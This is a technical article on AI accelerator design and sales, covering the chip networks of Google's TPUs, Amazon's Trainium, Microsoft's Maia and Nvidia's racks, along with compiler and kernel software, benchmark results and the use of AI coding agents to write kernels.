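Some problems could only be solved in the hardware. During training, DeepSeek had to use up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks to move data between GPUs, which left fewer for the model's arithmetic. It also invented a number format that was more accurate than the usual eight-bit formats in tests on smaller models. DeepSeek did not use the format because the H800 had no circuits for converting to and from it, and the conversion could add 50% to 100% to the communication time. Google was able to solve a similar problem in the 8i by adding a new unit, whereas DeepSeek could only publish a list of requests for chipmakers, including dedicated circuits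 for communication.

ServeTheHome reports that Google has begun to give outside customers more weight when it designs chips, although its own workloads still matter a great deal. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the TPU 8tx is for governments and regulated companies. Google could announce the 8tx within months of the 8t because the 8tx reuses that chip. A new buyer that wants a different balance of arithmetic and memory will probably have to wait two or three years for the next design.

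## Networks that join thousands of chips into one machine

Even a buyer whose models suit a TPU or a Trainium exactly also needs the network that connects the chips. Large models run on many accelerators at once, and these constantly exchange results, so a chip without its network is far less useful than a buyer would expect from its peak speed. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have therefore designed networks along with their chips.

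### Why one chip is not enough

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store two copies of the weight at different precisions, its gradient (the correction computed from the latest examples) and two running averages of past gradients. A model the size of Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, would need 17.6 terabytes, which would fill the HBM of 82 TPU 8t chips.

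Training on a single chip would also take too long. Training takes about six operations for each weight in use, for every token. If Ergo were trained on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed number, a single 8t running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 42 years.

Engineers divide the work in several ways, and each creates different network traffic. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three methods in the table. The fourth applies to mixture-of-experts models such as Ergo and DeepSeek-V3.

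| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the training examples | Gradients, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every large multiplication | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Results, passed on to the next layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, sent to the chips that hold their experts |

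Large training jobs usually combine these methods, and the compiler or an engineer assigns work to each chip. Chips can do some other work while data is on its way, but they have to wait when that work runs out.

### How 64 chips add up their results

In data parallelism, each chip calculates gradients from its own examples, and all the chips then need the sum of those gradients. An operation called an all-reduce gives every chip that sum. It is a form of collective communication, an exchange in which a whole group of chips takes part.

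A common method arranges the chips in a ring. With four chips, each one divides its gradients into four parts and sends one part to its neighbor, which adds its own matching part and passes on the sum. After three such steps, every chip holds the complete total for one part. The chips then pass these totals around the ring, and after three more steps each chip has all four.

With N chips, there are 2(N − 1) steps. If the gradients take up S bytes, each chip sends S/N bytes per step. At a bandwidth of B bytes per second, the whole exchange takes

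t ≈ 2(N − 1)/N · S/B

The 16-bit gradients for five billion of a model's weights take up 10 gigabytes. An all-reduce of these gradients across 64 chips takes about 33 milliseconds if each chip can send 600 gigabytes per second, which is roughly what an Ironwood TPU can send to its neighbors. At 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of a common data center network card, it takes about 394 milliseconds. Adding chips hardly changes the time, because each of the N chips sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, and that factor never exceeds 2.

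Suppose the chips need 300 milliseconds to calculate the gradients and can send them while they calculate. The chips never wait with the fast network, but with the slow one each training step takes 394 milliseconds and the chips are idle for almost a quarter of it.

The formula leaves out the short delay each time data passes from one chip to the next. If that delay is one microsecond, the 126 steps add about an eighth of a millisecond, which makes no difference in training but can matter a great deal in inference. Chips that generate text for 64 users may exchange only about a megabyte at a time, which takes three microseconds to send at 600 gigabytes per second, but the ring would add 126 microseconds of delay. Software uses other methods for such small exchanges, but the data still has to cross the network, so it helps to have few hops between any two chips.

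### Google's cubes and mirrors

Google solved many of the problems of large networks in TPU v4, which it has used since 2020. The previous generation, TPU v3, joined up to 1,024 chips in a two-dimensional torus, a grid in which every chip links to its four neighbors and the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite edge. Each row and column therefore forms a ring, which suits an all-reduce.

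To connect 4,096 chips in a TPU v4 pod, Google added a third dimension to the network, so that each chip has six neighbors. Counting the links that wrap around from one edge to the opposite edge, a cut through the middle of a 64 by 64 grid crosses 128 links, while a cut through the middle of a 16 by 16 by 16 block crosses 512. The two halves of the pod can therefore exchange four times as much data at once, which helps when every chip has to send data to every other chip.

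Electrical cables cannot reach distant racks, and optical links cost more than ten times as much. Google therefore built the pod from cubes of 4 by 4 by 4 chips. A cube's 64 TPUs and their 16 hosts fit in one rack, which is small enough for electrical cables. An 8 by 8 by 8 cube would have needed several racks.

Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing optical links, for a total of 96. These connect to 48 optical circuit switches that Google designed itself. Each switch receives two links from every cube, one from each of two opposite faces. The 64 cubes of a full pod therefore use 128 ports on each switch, leaving eight spare ports for tests and repairs.

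An ordinary network switch turns light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet on. Google's switch uses tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fiber into another. It does not process the data, so it needs very little power and can carry whatever data rate the fibers can. Moving the mirrors takes milliseconds, which is too slow to redirect individual packets, so Google sets them once for each training job.

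Google originally chose these switches largely to cope with failures. A pod has 1,024 hosts, and training stops if any host in the job fails. Suppose each host works 99% of the time. A job on 1,024 TPUs needs 256 hosts. If cables tied it to 256 particular hosts, all of them would be working only about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁶). With the mirrors, the job can use any 16 cubes whose hosts all work. About 85% of the cubes meet that condition (0.99¹⁶), or 54 of the 64. That is enough for three such jobs, which together use 75% of the pod, the same figure Jouppi and colleagues reach.

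The switches also made pods easier to install and share. Google could not use a TPU v3 system until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place and tested, so one late part delayed the entire machine. In TPU v4, each cube could start work as soon as its 64 chips were ready. When a job needs 256 chips, the scheduling software can pick any four free cubes instead of finding 256 adjacent idle chips. It can also isolate one customer's cubes from everyone else's.

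Users can also choose the shape of their part of the pod. A group of 512 chips can form a cube of 8 by 8 by 8, or a long block of 4 by 4 by 32 for a model divided into many successive stages. An automated search that varied both the shape of the network and the division of the model made one language model train 2.3 times as fast as a novice's setup on the same number of chips. For GPT-3, the search made training 1.2 times as fast as an expert's setup. Because the search changed both things, the network accounts for only part of these gains.

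The switches, fibers and optical modules made up less than 5% of the pod's capital cost and less than 3% of its power use. Those shares exclude the electrical cables in the racks and the router built into every TPU, so the network as a whole cost more.

Google also simulated a more conventional design that linked groups of eight TPUs to one another over InfiniBand, a standard high-speed network. That pod would have needed 568 InfiniBand switches instead of 48 optical ones. An all-reduce would have taken 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but a whole training job might have been only about 10% slower, because chips spend most of their time calculating. The simulation ignored the work hosts do to handle network traffic, which can be considerable, so the real slowdown could have been larger. An outside buyer with a standard network could still probably have kept most of TPU v4's speed, but would have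 lost the ability to work around failures and to add one rack at a time.

### What changed in the eighth generation

Google kept the three-dimensional torus for its new training chip, TPU 8t. A pod has 9,600 chips, according to Converge Digest's *Google Unveils 8th Gen TPUs, AI Hypercomputer with Million Scale Clusters*. That is more than twice as many as a TPU v4 pod has. A new scale-out network called Virgo joins up to 134,000 TPUs and gives each one 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth, four times as much as before, XPU.pub reports. daily.dev's *TPU 8t and TPU 8i technical deep dive* puts the largest training cluster at more than a million chips.

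Virgo's 400 gigabits per second is the same speed as the 50 gigabytes per second in the earlier example, so engineers still have to keep the heaviest traffic, such as the partial results of tensor parallelism, inside a pod.

Google dropped the torus for its inference chip, TPU 8i, because it made data travel too far. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, as saying that the old way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput". Latency is the delay before data arrives.

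The new layout, Boardfly, has three levels. Each board holds four directly linked chips, eight interlinked boards form a group, and 36 groups, all linked to each other, form a pod of 1,152 chips. A message may need three hops to reach the chip with a link to the right group, one to cross to that group and three more to reach its destination. This makes a maximum of seven hops, which matches the figure in SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Google measured up to 50% less latency.

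The 8i also has 19.2 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth, twice that of the previous generation. Its pod is much smaller than the 8t's, but serving a model rarely takes thousands of chips.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon has moved away from the torus too. Trainium2 systems joined 64 chips in a 4 by 4 by 4 torus, much like one of Google's cubes. In Trainium3, Amazon put switches between the chips, so data no longer has to pass through other accelerators. This suits mixture-of-experts models, whose tokens may have to go to any chip in the group.

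Nvidia's racks work in a similar way. A GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips, and each GPU has one NVLink connection to every switch chip. Each switch chip has 72 ports, which limits this layout to 72 GPUs. Larger groups would need a second layer of switches and, usually, optical links.

Nvidia's bandwidth drops sharply between racks. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft deploys world's first 'supercomputer-scale' GB300 NVL72 Azure cluster* describes a cluster of 4,608 GPUs in 64 racks. Within each rack, NVLink carries 130 terabytes per second in total, or about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per GPU. Between racks, each GPU has 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second of InfiniBand bandwidth. The 10-gigabyte all-reduce would take about 22 milliseconds inside one rack and 197 milliseconds at the speed available between racks.

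Microsoft chose Ethernet, the standard network of offices and data centers, for both jobs. Four chips on each Maia 200 board connect directly to one another. Guthrie explained in January that the same protocols carry data within a rack and between racks, so programmers do not have to deal with two networks.

Each of Microsoft's Maia 200 chips has 28 network interfaces, and the network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost, according to Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026) in *Maia 200: A Software Defined Dataflow System for Large-scale AI Acceleration*. They attribute the low cost partly to a layout of mostly fixed links, which need fewer switches and cables. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* counts only nine of each chip's 56 lanes as direct connections on the board and assigns the other 47 to the wider network. Both accounts can be right if the wider network also contains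 many fixed links. Microsoft's 20% is not comparable with Google's 5%, which covers only the optical parts.

| System | Largest group | Bandwidth per chip, each way | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 4,096 | 300 GB/s | 3D torus with optical switches between racks |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 1,200 GB/s | Boardfly: boards of four, groups of 32, 36 groups |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | Roughly 1,000–1,300 GB/s | Switches between all chips |
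| Microsoft Maia 200 | 6,144 | 1,400 GB/s | Ethernet: direct links in groups of four, then a wider network |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | One layer of switches between all GPUs |

The group sizes are not fully comparable. Maia's 1,400 gigabytes per second must carry traffic both within and between racks, whereas Nvidia's 900 and Amazon's figure cover only the scale-up network. A Maia chip also cannot use its full bandwidth to reach one distant chip if many others are sending data over the same links.

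InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans for Maia 300's single Ethernet network to also carry stored conversations from the chips that process prompts to the chips that generate answers. A 100,000-token Llama conversation takes up 52 gigabytes, which one chip would need about 37 milliseconds to send at Maia 200's full bandwidth and more than a second at 50 gigabytes per second.

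### What a buyer has to take

A customer who bought a single TPU v4 board would own four chips with six links each. Eight of those 24 links connect the four chips to one another, and the other 16 are for connecting to chips on other boards. The board could run a small model well enough, but the customer would have paid for 16 links it could not use.

A rack is a more sensible purchase, and many customers could manage with one. On one day in November 2022, about 43% of the TPU v4 slices that Google's users ran had 64 chips or fewer, so each would have fitted in one rack. But these slices accounted for only about 3% of the chips, and slices of 2,048 chips or more accounted for over half, so the few customers who would buy most of the chips need entire pods.

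The seller of a pod has to supply the switches, cables, liquid cooling and hosts. In the eighth generation, even the hosts are mostly Google's own, because the 8t and 8i both use its Axion processor, according to Google. The buyer also needs scheduling software that finds working cubes, sets the mirrors and restarts a job after a failure. Google wrote its software for data centers where it controls everything else, so to sell a pod it has to make that software work without its other systems.

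A cloud provider can also keep a pod in use more easily than a buyer can. In the example with 99% reliable hosts, a buyer who trains one model on 48 cubes has about six working cubes left over. Google can rent those cubes to customers with small jobs, but the buyer may have no use for them.

Nvidia long avoided much of this difficulty by selling servers with eight GPUs. Each server was useful alone, and customers could connect many of them with InfiniBand or Ethernet. When Nvidia moved to racks of 72 GPUs, it already sold the rest of the network, because it had bought the InfiniBand maker Mellanox in 2020. Its success with racks suggests that a company can sell a large, tightly connected system to customers if it supplies all of it.

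Google has begun to do the same. The network makes a sale bigger and more complicated and rules out many small buyers, but it does not stop a company from selling.

### Testing Trainium in other companies' buildings

Amazon is testing Trainium in data centers run by outside operators, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026). The tests use different network equipment and should show how much of the chip's performance depends on AWS. TechSpot reports that Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant lead the engineers running the tests.

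The tests probably concern the scale-out network more than the links inside a system. Amazon can ship a Trainium3 system with its own switches and cables installed, so the chips inside it can communicate the same way in a customer's building. Between systems, however, AWS uses its own network cards and its own protocol, which spreads the packets of one message over many paths. A customer may already have switches from Cisco, Arista or Nvidia, which can handle congestion and lost packets differently. If one link slows down, every chip in an all-reduce must wait.

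Amazon has published no test results. The tests could show that a Trainium system works with other equipment but runs more slowly, in which case a buyer would get less for its money than an AWS customer does. EconoTimes similarly notes that Amazon has so far demonstrated Trainium's cost and power efficiency mainly in its own data centers.

Amazon plans to sell complete systems, so it can choose everything inside them and test only the connections to the outside. That limits the number of combinations it has to support.

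### Would shared standards make selling easier?

Several groups of companies are trying to replace proprietary scale-up networks with ones built to common standards. If they succeed, a buyer could connect accelerators using switches from any of several suppliers, and a company like Amazon would have less to test and support. As of December 2026, they have only partly succeeded.

Ethernet is the furthest along, because Microsoft already uses it for Maia 200. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, emphasizes that many companies supply Ethernet switches, network cards, cables, optics and software (Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI Hardware Innovation*). But Microsoft runs its own transport protocol over Ethernet. Another company's accelerator would have to support that protocol to exchange data with Maia chips, even though standard switches can forward the data.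 In October 2025 Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others set up a group called ESUN to agree on common rules for Ethernet inside racks and pods.

UALink is a new standard for connecting accelerators. Its backers, including AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, published the first version in April 2025. It supports groups of up to 1,024 chips. UALink also needs switches to carry its messages, and AMD designed its Helios rack to send them through Ethernet switches. Although Google backs the standard, its TPU 8t and 8i still use its own private links.

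Nvidia announced another option, NVLink Fusion, in May 2025. It lets other chip designers license NVLink technology and connect their processors to Nvidia's switches. Amazon said in December 2025 that Trainium4 would support it. That would let Amazon use a proven network and rack design, but Amazon would depend on its main competitor for an important part of the product, and Nvidia would earn money from each system. Trainium4 is not in production yet, so customers cannot buy or rent a Trainium with NVLink.

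Common link standards would help Amazon and Microsoft more than Google, whose optical switches and torus are hard to replace with standard parts. They would also make it easier for buyers to switch to another supplier's accelerators, so a company that wants to keep its customers has some reason to hesitate to adopt them. The standards would not cover cooling, scheduling software or programs tuned to a particular layout.

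The companies' sales so far suggest that the lack of a network standard was not the main obstacle to selling their chips. Google, whose network is the most unusual of the three, was the first to deliver systems to customers' data centers. Microsoft's network is the closest to a standard, but the company has announced no plan to sell Maia.

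## Compilers, kernels and frameworks

A buyer with a complete TPU or Trainium system still needs software that translates a model into the chip's instructions. Most developers write models in PyTorch and run them on Nvidia's GPUs first. How well the same code runs on another chip depends on that chip's compiler and the kernels engineers have written for it.

### One layer, from code to instructions

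A language model contains many feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The layer below starts with a table x that has one row per token, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights:

h = x · W₁

a = max(0, h)²

y = a · W₂

Amazon's Ergo uses this squared function. Xie and colleagues point out that the function is simple enough to combine easily with other operations. Suppose the layer processes 4,096 tokens, with 8,192 numbers per token in x and y and 16,384 in h and a.

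PyTorch normally runs in eager mode, sending each operation to the chip as soon as the program reaches it. This makes errors easy to find, but the chip gets only one small job at a time. To compile the layer instead, PyTorch uses a tool called Torch Dynamo, which reads the Python code and records the operations (multiply, take the maximum, square, multiply) as a graph. JAX gets a similar graph by running the function once with placeholders instead of numbers.

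For a TPU, the software then rewrites the graph in StableHLO, a set of about 100 basic instructions described in OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*. Each instruction works on tables of a fixed size. If the next batch has 4,000 tokens instead of 4,096, the software must recompile the layer or fill the missing rows with zeros. Operators usually compile for a few sizes and pad each batch to the next size up. With sizes of 64 and 128, a batch of 70 is padded to 128, and 45% of the work is wasted.

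Next, Google's compiler, XLA, looks for operations it can fuse, so that the chip carries them out together without writing the intermediate results to memory. The table h takes up 134 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Without fusion, the chip writes h to memory, reads it to take the maximum, writes the result, reads that to square it, writes a, and reads a for the second multiplication. Those six transfers move 805 megabytes. With the maximum and the square fused into the first multiplication, the chip only has to write a and read it back, which moves 268 megabytes. At the memory speed of Google's TPU 8i, fusion saves about 62 microseconds. The two multiplications take about 218 microseconds at the chip's four-bit peak, so fusion matters even in a layer that consists mostly of multiplication.

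If the layer runs on eight chips, the compiler also has to divide it. An engineer usually marks how to split some of the tables, and XLA works out the rest. Giving each chip 2,048 columns of W₁ and the matching 2,048 rows of W₂ works well. Each chip can then calculate its own part of a without waiting for the others, and the chips add up their partial results once, at the end. Splitting W₁ by rows would be worse because each chip would hold only part of every number in h. Since (p + q)² is not p² + q², the chips would have to add up those parts before squaring. XLA inserts the steps that exchange data between chips and tries to run them during other calculations.

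The compiler then plans how each chip uses its memory. A chip's share of W₁ is about 34 megabytes, so the compiler cuts it into blocks that suit the matrix unit and schedules each block's transfer from HBM to SRAM. The chip should fetch the next block while it works on the current one, so both must fit in SRAM. This plan is especially important on a TPU, because Google left out the caches that would otherwise keep useful data nearby.

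Finally, XLA turns the plan into the chip's instructions. The software caches the compiled program and reuses it for tables of the same size.

### Where a compiler needs a kernel

XLA handles the feed-forward layer well, but attention is harder. In attention, each token gets a score s for every earlier token, and the model uses the scores to form a weighted average of stored values v:

output = Σ exp(sᵢ) · vᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ)

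A chip that followed the formula literally would calculate and store all the scores first. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, they take up about 2.1 gigabytes for each attention head, and models have dozens of heads. *FlashAttention* (Dao et al., 2022) avoids this with a kernel that processes the scores in blocks. The kernel keeps running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction and rescales them when a larger score appears, so it never stores the full table. It gives the same answer using a different procedure, which a compiler that only fuses neighboring operations would not find.

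In a chat service, the kernel must also handle conversations of very different lengths, whose stored data is scattered across memory in small pages. Google wrote a TPU kernel for this in Pallas, its language for low-level TPU programming, and the PyTorch project added it to the tools for serving models on TPUs. According to Google Cloud, XLA performs well on a broad range of models, and custom kernels improve performance further for particular combinations of model and chip.

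The work on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 shows what such tuning involves. Some of the model's layers keep a table S as a running summary of the conversation and update it for each token by adding Δkᵀ. They then multiply the new table by a vector q. In the original order, the TPU's matrix unit had to wait until another unit had finished the update. Google's engineers rewrote the product:

(S + Δkᵀ) q = Sq + Δ(kᵀq)

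The matrix unit can now calculate Sq during the update, and kᵀq is a single number that takes almost no time to calculate. Ibarra and colleagues report that this raised the throughput of the whole system by 2.8% to 4.5%.

A poor choice of block size can make a model much slower. One attention kernel for Google's Ironwood chip fetched and processed data in blocks of about 16,000 tokens, which left almost no SRAM for fetching the next block in advance. Engineers kept that block size for fetching but reduced it to 4,000 tokens for processing. This raised a small test model's output from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens a second, an increase of almost half.

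### What goes wrong on an unfamiliar chip

The simplest failure is a framework function that is missing on a particular chip. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince and colleagues ran samples of functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow (an older Google framework) and JAX on GPUs and TPUs. On TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely, and those that worked were generally slower than on a GPU. JAX, which Google develops alongside the TPU, had few failures when moved between the two kinds of chip.

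The study counted rare functions as well as common ones, so the 44% isn't the share of models that would have failed. Timing functions one by one also puts TPUs at a disadvantage, since XLA gains much of its speed from fusing several operations. But the contrast between PyTorch and JAX on the same chip shows that most of the trouble came from the software.

PyTorch ran on TPUs through PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020. It collected operations to compile later and had no true eager mode. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), developers had to mark in their code where each compiled section began and ended, compiling was very slow, and the software lagged behind new PyTorch features. PyTorch/XLA also required every chip in a job to run exactly the same program. In ordinary PyTorch code, one process often does a little extra work, such as writing a log, and developers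 had to find and remove such differences, according to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026).

Google has since closed much of this gap. By October 2026, its new PyTorch software, TorchTPU, supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, and Google had run the 5,000 most downloaded models on the Hugging Face website without adapting them. In principle, a developer only has to replace "cuda" with "tpu" where the program sets its device. Simpson says this change alone won't give the chip's best speed, because a model's dimensions may suit a GPU better.

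Those dimensions can greatly reduce performance without producing an error message. A GPU multiplies small blocks of numbers, so it can handle many sizes efficiently. Ironwood's matrix unit is 256 wide, and the compiler has to fill any unused part with zeros. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses an attention size of 64, so its attention multiplications can reach at most 25% of the unit's peak, while DeepSeek's size of 192 could reach about 75%. Ibarra and colleagues say that a model with suitable sizes takes weeks to tune, while one with unsuitable sizes needs new kernels before it can match a GPU.

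Padding can also waste memory. For models that keep only one set of stored attention data on each device, half of every memory block on Ironwood held only padding. Engineers rearranged the data so that twice as much fit. With 128 users at once, throughput rose by 16.5%, and the median wait for the first token fell by 95% because requests no longer queued for memory.

### Four software stacks

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each offer an automatic route for ordinary PyTorch code and a low-level route for experts.

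| Company | Automatic route | Low-level route | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | PyTorch through TorchTPU, or JAX; both use XLA | Pallas | TorchTPU open source since October |
| Amazon | PyTorch through TorchNeuron | NKI | TorchNeuron in public beta since October |
| Microsoft | PyTorch and Triton | NPL | Maia software kit in preview since January |
| Nvidia | PyTorch, whose compiler generates Triton kernels | CUDA | In general use for many years |

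TorchTPU, which Google began with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025, runs PyTorch directly on the TPU. It still relies on XLA and Pallas, so existing kernels remain useful. A new kind of eager mode briefly holds back operations and fuses them into larger ones. Basile and colleagues report that this is 50% to more than 100% faster than running them one at a time, with no extra work for the developer.

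Amazon has followed the same path. Its Neuron software also relied on PyTorch/XLA at first, and Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that researchers had to relearn how to write a training program. Amazon then hired the engineer who had led Google's effort to run PyTorch directly on TPUs. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* that Amazon opened the replacement, TorchNeuron, to all developers in October and released its source code.

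TechSpot calls Amazon's automatic route "easy mode" and its low-level one "hard mode". In hard mode, engineers use the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) to order operations and manage the chip's memory themselves. Chen and Patel tried the automatic route on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, but hit several bugs and judged it "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. They rated Amazon's profiler well above Nvidia's.

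Microsoft's software development kit for Maia accepts kernels written in Triton, a language from OpenAI that many GPU programmers already know. It also supports NPL, a lower-level language that gives programmers closer control of the chip. SemiAnalysis does not list Maia among the chips in InferenceX, its public test of inference performance, so outsiders cannot yet compare the results of Microsoft's tools with those of other companies' tools.

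Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007, and researchers have since written most of their kernels for it. Developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, concentrate on Nvidia when a new model comes out, so it usually runs well on Nvidia chips on the day of its release. Nvidia also keeps improving its own software after releasing each chip. After tests of early samples of its Rubin chips, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) expected further gains as the software matured, as had happened with the previous generation, Blackwell. Google and Amazon are therefore trying to catch up with software that is still getting faster.

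### Why the owner can live with gaps

Google's model teams can work around gaps in TPU software because they know which operations their models need and can talk to the people who write the compiler, XLA. If XLA handles an operation badly, a model team can ask for a fix, write a kernel with the compiler team's help or change the model. An outside developer with the same problem has to file a report and wait for a new version, often without knowing whether the problem is in the model, the compiler or the chip.

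Outside customers also need the compiler to support many more operations. Suppose a compiler has a 99% chance of handling each operation correctly, independently of the others. A model that uses 40 different operations then has only a 67% chance of running (0.99⁴⁰). At 99.9%, the chance is 96%. A chip's owner can fix the few operations that fail in its own model and ignore the rest, but a supplier with hundreds of customers will eventually encounter nearly every gap.

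Chen and Patel see a similar difference between inference and training. A company serving a finished model can tune the same few kernels for months, but researchers training new models try many designs and need a broad range of functions. They think this is why Trainium was long good for inference but poorly suited to research. The trouble began with the first Trainium in 2022, when software bugs and a weak network put off customers, according to SemiAnalysis.

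These software gaps discourage tenants as well as buyers, because a company that runs its own model on a rented TPU uses the same compiler as one that owns the machine. Poor software alone therefore cannot explain why Google and Amazon rented out their chips instead of selling them, but it does make selling riskier. If few tenants can program a chip, the cloud company can still run its own models on it and charge customers for the output. A buyer has no such fallback unless it can get its own models to run on the chip.

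Google delivered the first TPU systems it sold in the second quarter of 2026, while TorchTPU was still in private testing. The first known buyer, Anthropic, had enough specialists to do without TorchTPU.

### Anthropic, Meta and Reactor

SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that Anthropic ran its own inference software on Trainium, with kernels written entirely in NKI. At an AWS conference that month, Anthropic's Jonathan Gray explained how its engineers had tuned eight-bit multiplications, attention and the exchange of data between chips. They kept the matrix unit busy about 60% of the time on Trainium2 and more than 90% on Trainium3. These figures describe selected kernels, so the whole model probably gained less.

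Anthropic has reportedly pledged to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years, an average of more than $10 billion a year. Better kernels that raised the output of that capacity by 5% would be worth about $500 million a year, enough to pay 1,000 engineers at an assumed $500,000 each. For a customer spending a thousandth as much, the same gain would pay for one engineer. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told Bloomberg that Anthropic and OpenAI would put great effort into "the last 5% of performance".

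In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production through a new version of SGLang. The earlier version for TPUs needed JAX, but the new one uses PyTorch directly, so most models need no rewriting. According to the headline, the TPUs are in Meta's own data centers, which would go beyond the rental agreement reported in February.

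According to HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026), the new version of vLLM reached 700 tokens a second on Ironwood in tests, faster than Nvidia's GB200 systems. The article doesn't specify the model or the number of users. A single Ironwood chip processed more than 9,000 tokens a second for many users in InferenceX, so the 700 is presumably the speed for one user. By 2027, Google and its partners want new open models to be able to run on TPUs as soon as they are released.

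Meta's production use shows that the software can handle a demanding service, but its experience is not typical. Meta created PyTorch, and its engineers helped write TorchTPU, so it can reach the compiler's developers almost as easily as a team at Google can. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of what a bank or a university would face.

Reactor, a startup that provides AI infrastructure, is closer to an ordinary customer. Its engineers began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI coding agents. Co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen told Bloomberg that the company now has "the playbook", so a second model should take less time. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips, and TechSpot's account of the move doesn't include the finished model's speed or cost. Amazon could not easily lend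 employees to thousands of small customers.

### Trainium3 and Ironwood in InferenceX

SemiAnalysis published the first InferenceX results for Trainium3 in November 2026. The test, AgentX, replays AI agents' real coding sessions, which have long inputs and many separate requests. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) compared how much work each chip did per dollar at different response speeds for the user. Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin at every speed compared.

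Trainium3's lead over Nvidia's GB300 varied widely in tests where both systems ran GLM, an open Chinese model with 744 billion weights, in four-bit numbers on vLLM. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a 4% lead in the headline comparison and up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar in the best case. A buyer should therefore look at the result for the response speed it needs.

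The result also depends on the chip's cost. The comparison was based on a total cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip, evidently per hour. Under the earlier assumptions, a buyer who pays $22,500 for the chip, $12,000 for its place in a data center and $4,000 a year to run it would spend about $1.24 an hour over five years, 18% more. If GB300's cost stayed the same, Trainium3's best case would fall from 2.28 to about 1.9 times GB300's performance per dollar, and a 4% lead would become a deficit.

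Trainium3 was weaker on time to first token, as was Ironwood in SemiAnalysis's September test. With 256 requests at once, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, 3.8 on Nvidia's B200 and 2.4 on the B300. In this same setting, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. A company that processes documents overnight can ignore the delay, but a live chat service probably can't.

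Google's own teams separate prefill and decode, but the software that lets outside users do the same is unfinished. Completing it may remove some of the delay. Nvidia's GB300 racks, which did separate the two phases, delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Google's Ironwood TPU at medium response times, even though the comparison used Google's own low cost for the TPU. SemiAnalysis expects that gap to close once the software is ready.

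Amazon's engineers, including Diamant, explained the chip to SemiAnalysis and helped check the experiments. This makes errors less likely, but a new customer would have less help. The results are good evidence that Trainium3 can compete on cost when experts set it up, but they do not measure how much work that setup takes.

### Are AI coding agents removing the barrier?

TechSpot reports that Amazon used AI coding agents to help develop both of its routes to Trainium, and Chen and Patel also credit agents for the Neuron team's rapid progress. Agents are well suited to writing kernels because a program can check the result. The agent writes a kernel, compiles it, checks its output against a slow but reliable version, measures its speed and tries again.

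Two papers from late 2025 measured such systems on chips other than Nvidia's. In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond and colleagues at Meta had agents write missing PyTorch operations for MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. The agents produced working versions of 481 operations that passed more than 20,000 of PyTorch's standard tests. The team aimed for coverage rather than speed. The result is relevant to the failures that Mince and colleagues had found two years earlier, because a supplier could now fill hundreds of gaps without assigning an engineer to each.

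In *AccelOpt*, Zhang and colleagues used agents to speed up working NKI kernels written by language models. The agents repeatedly proposed and tested changes, keeping a record of what had helped. The kernels' average performance rose from 45% to 59% of the chip's attainable peak on Trainium2, and from 49% to 61% on the first Trainium. That is roughly a 30% gain on Trainium2, with about two fifths of the peak still unused. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so both papers probably understate what agents can do now.

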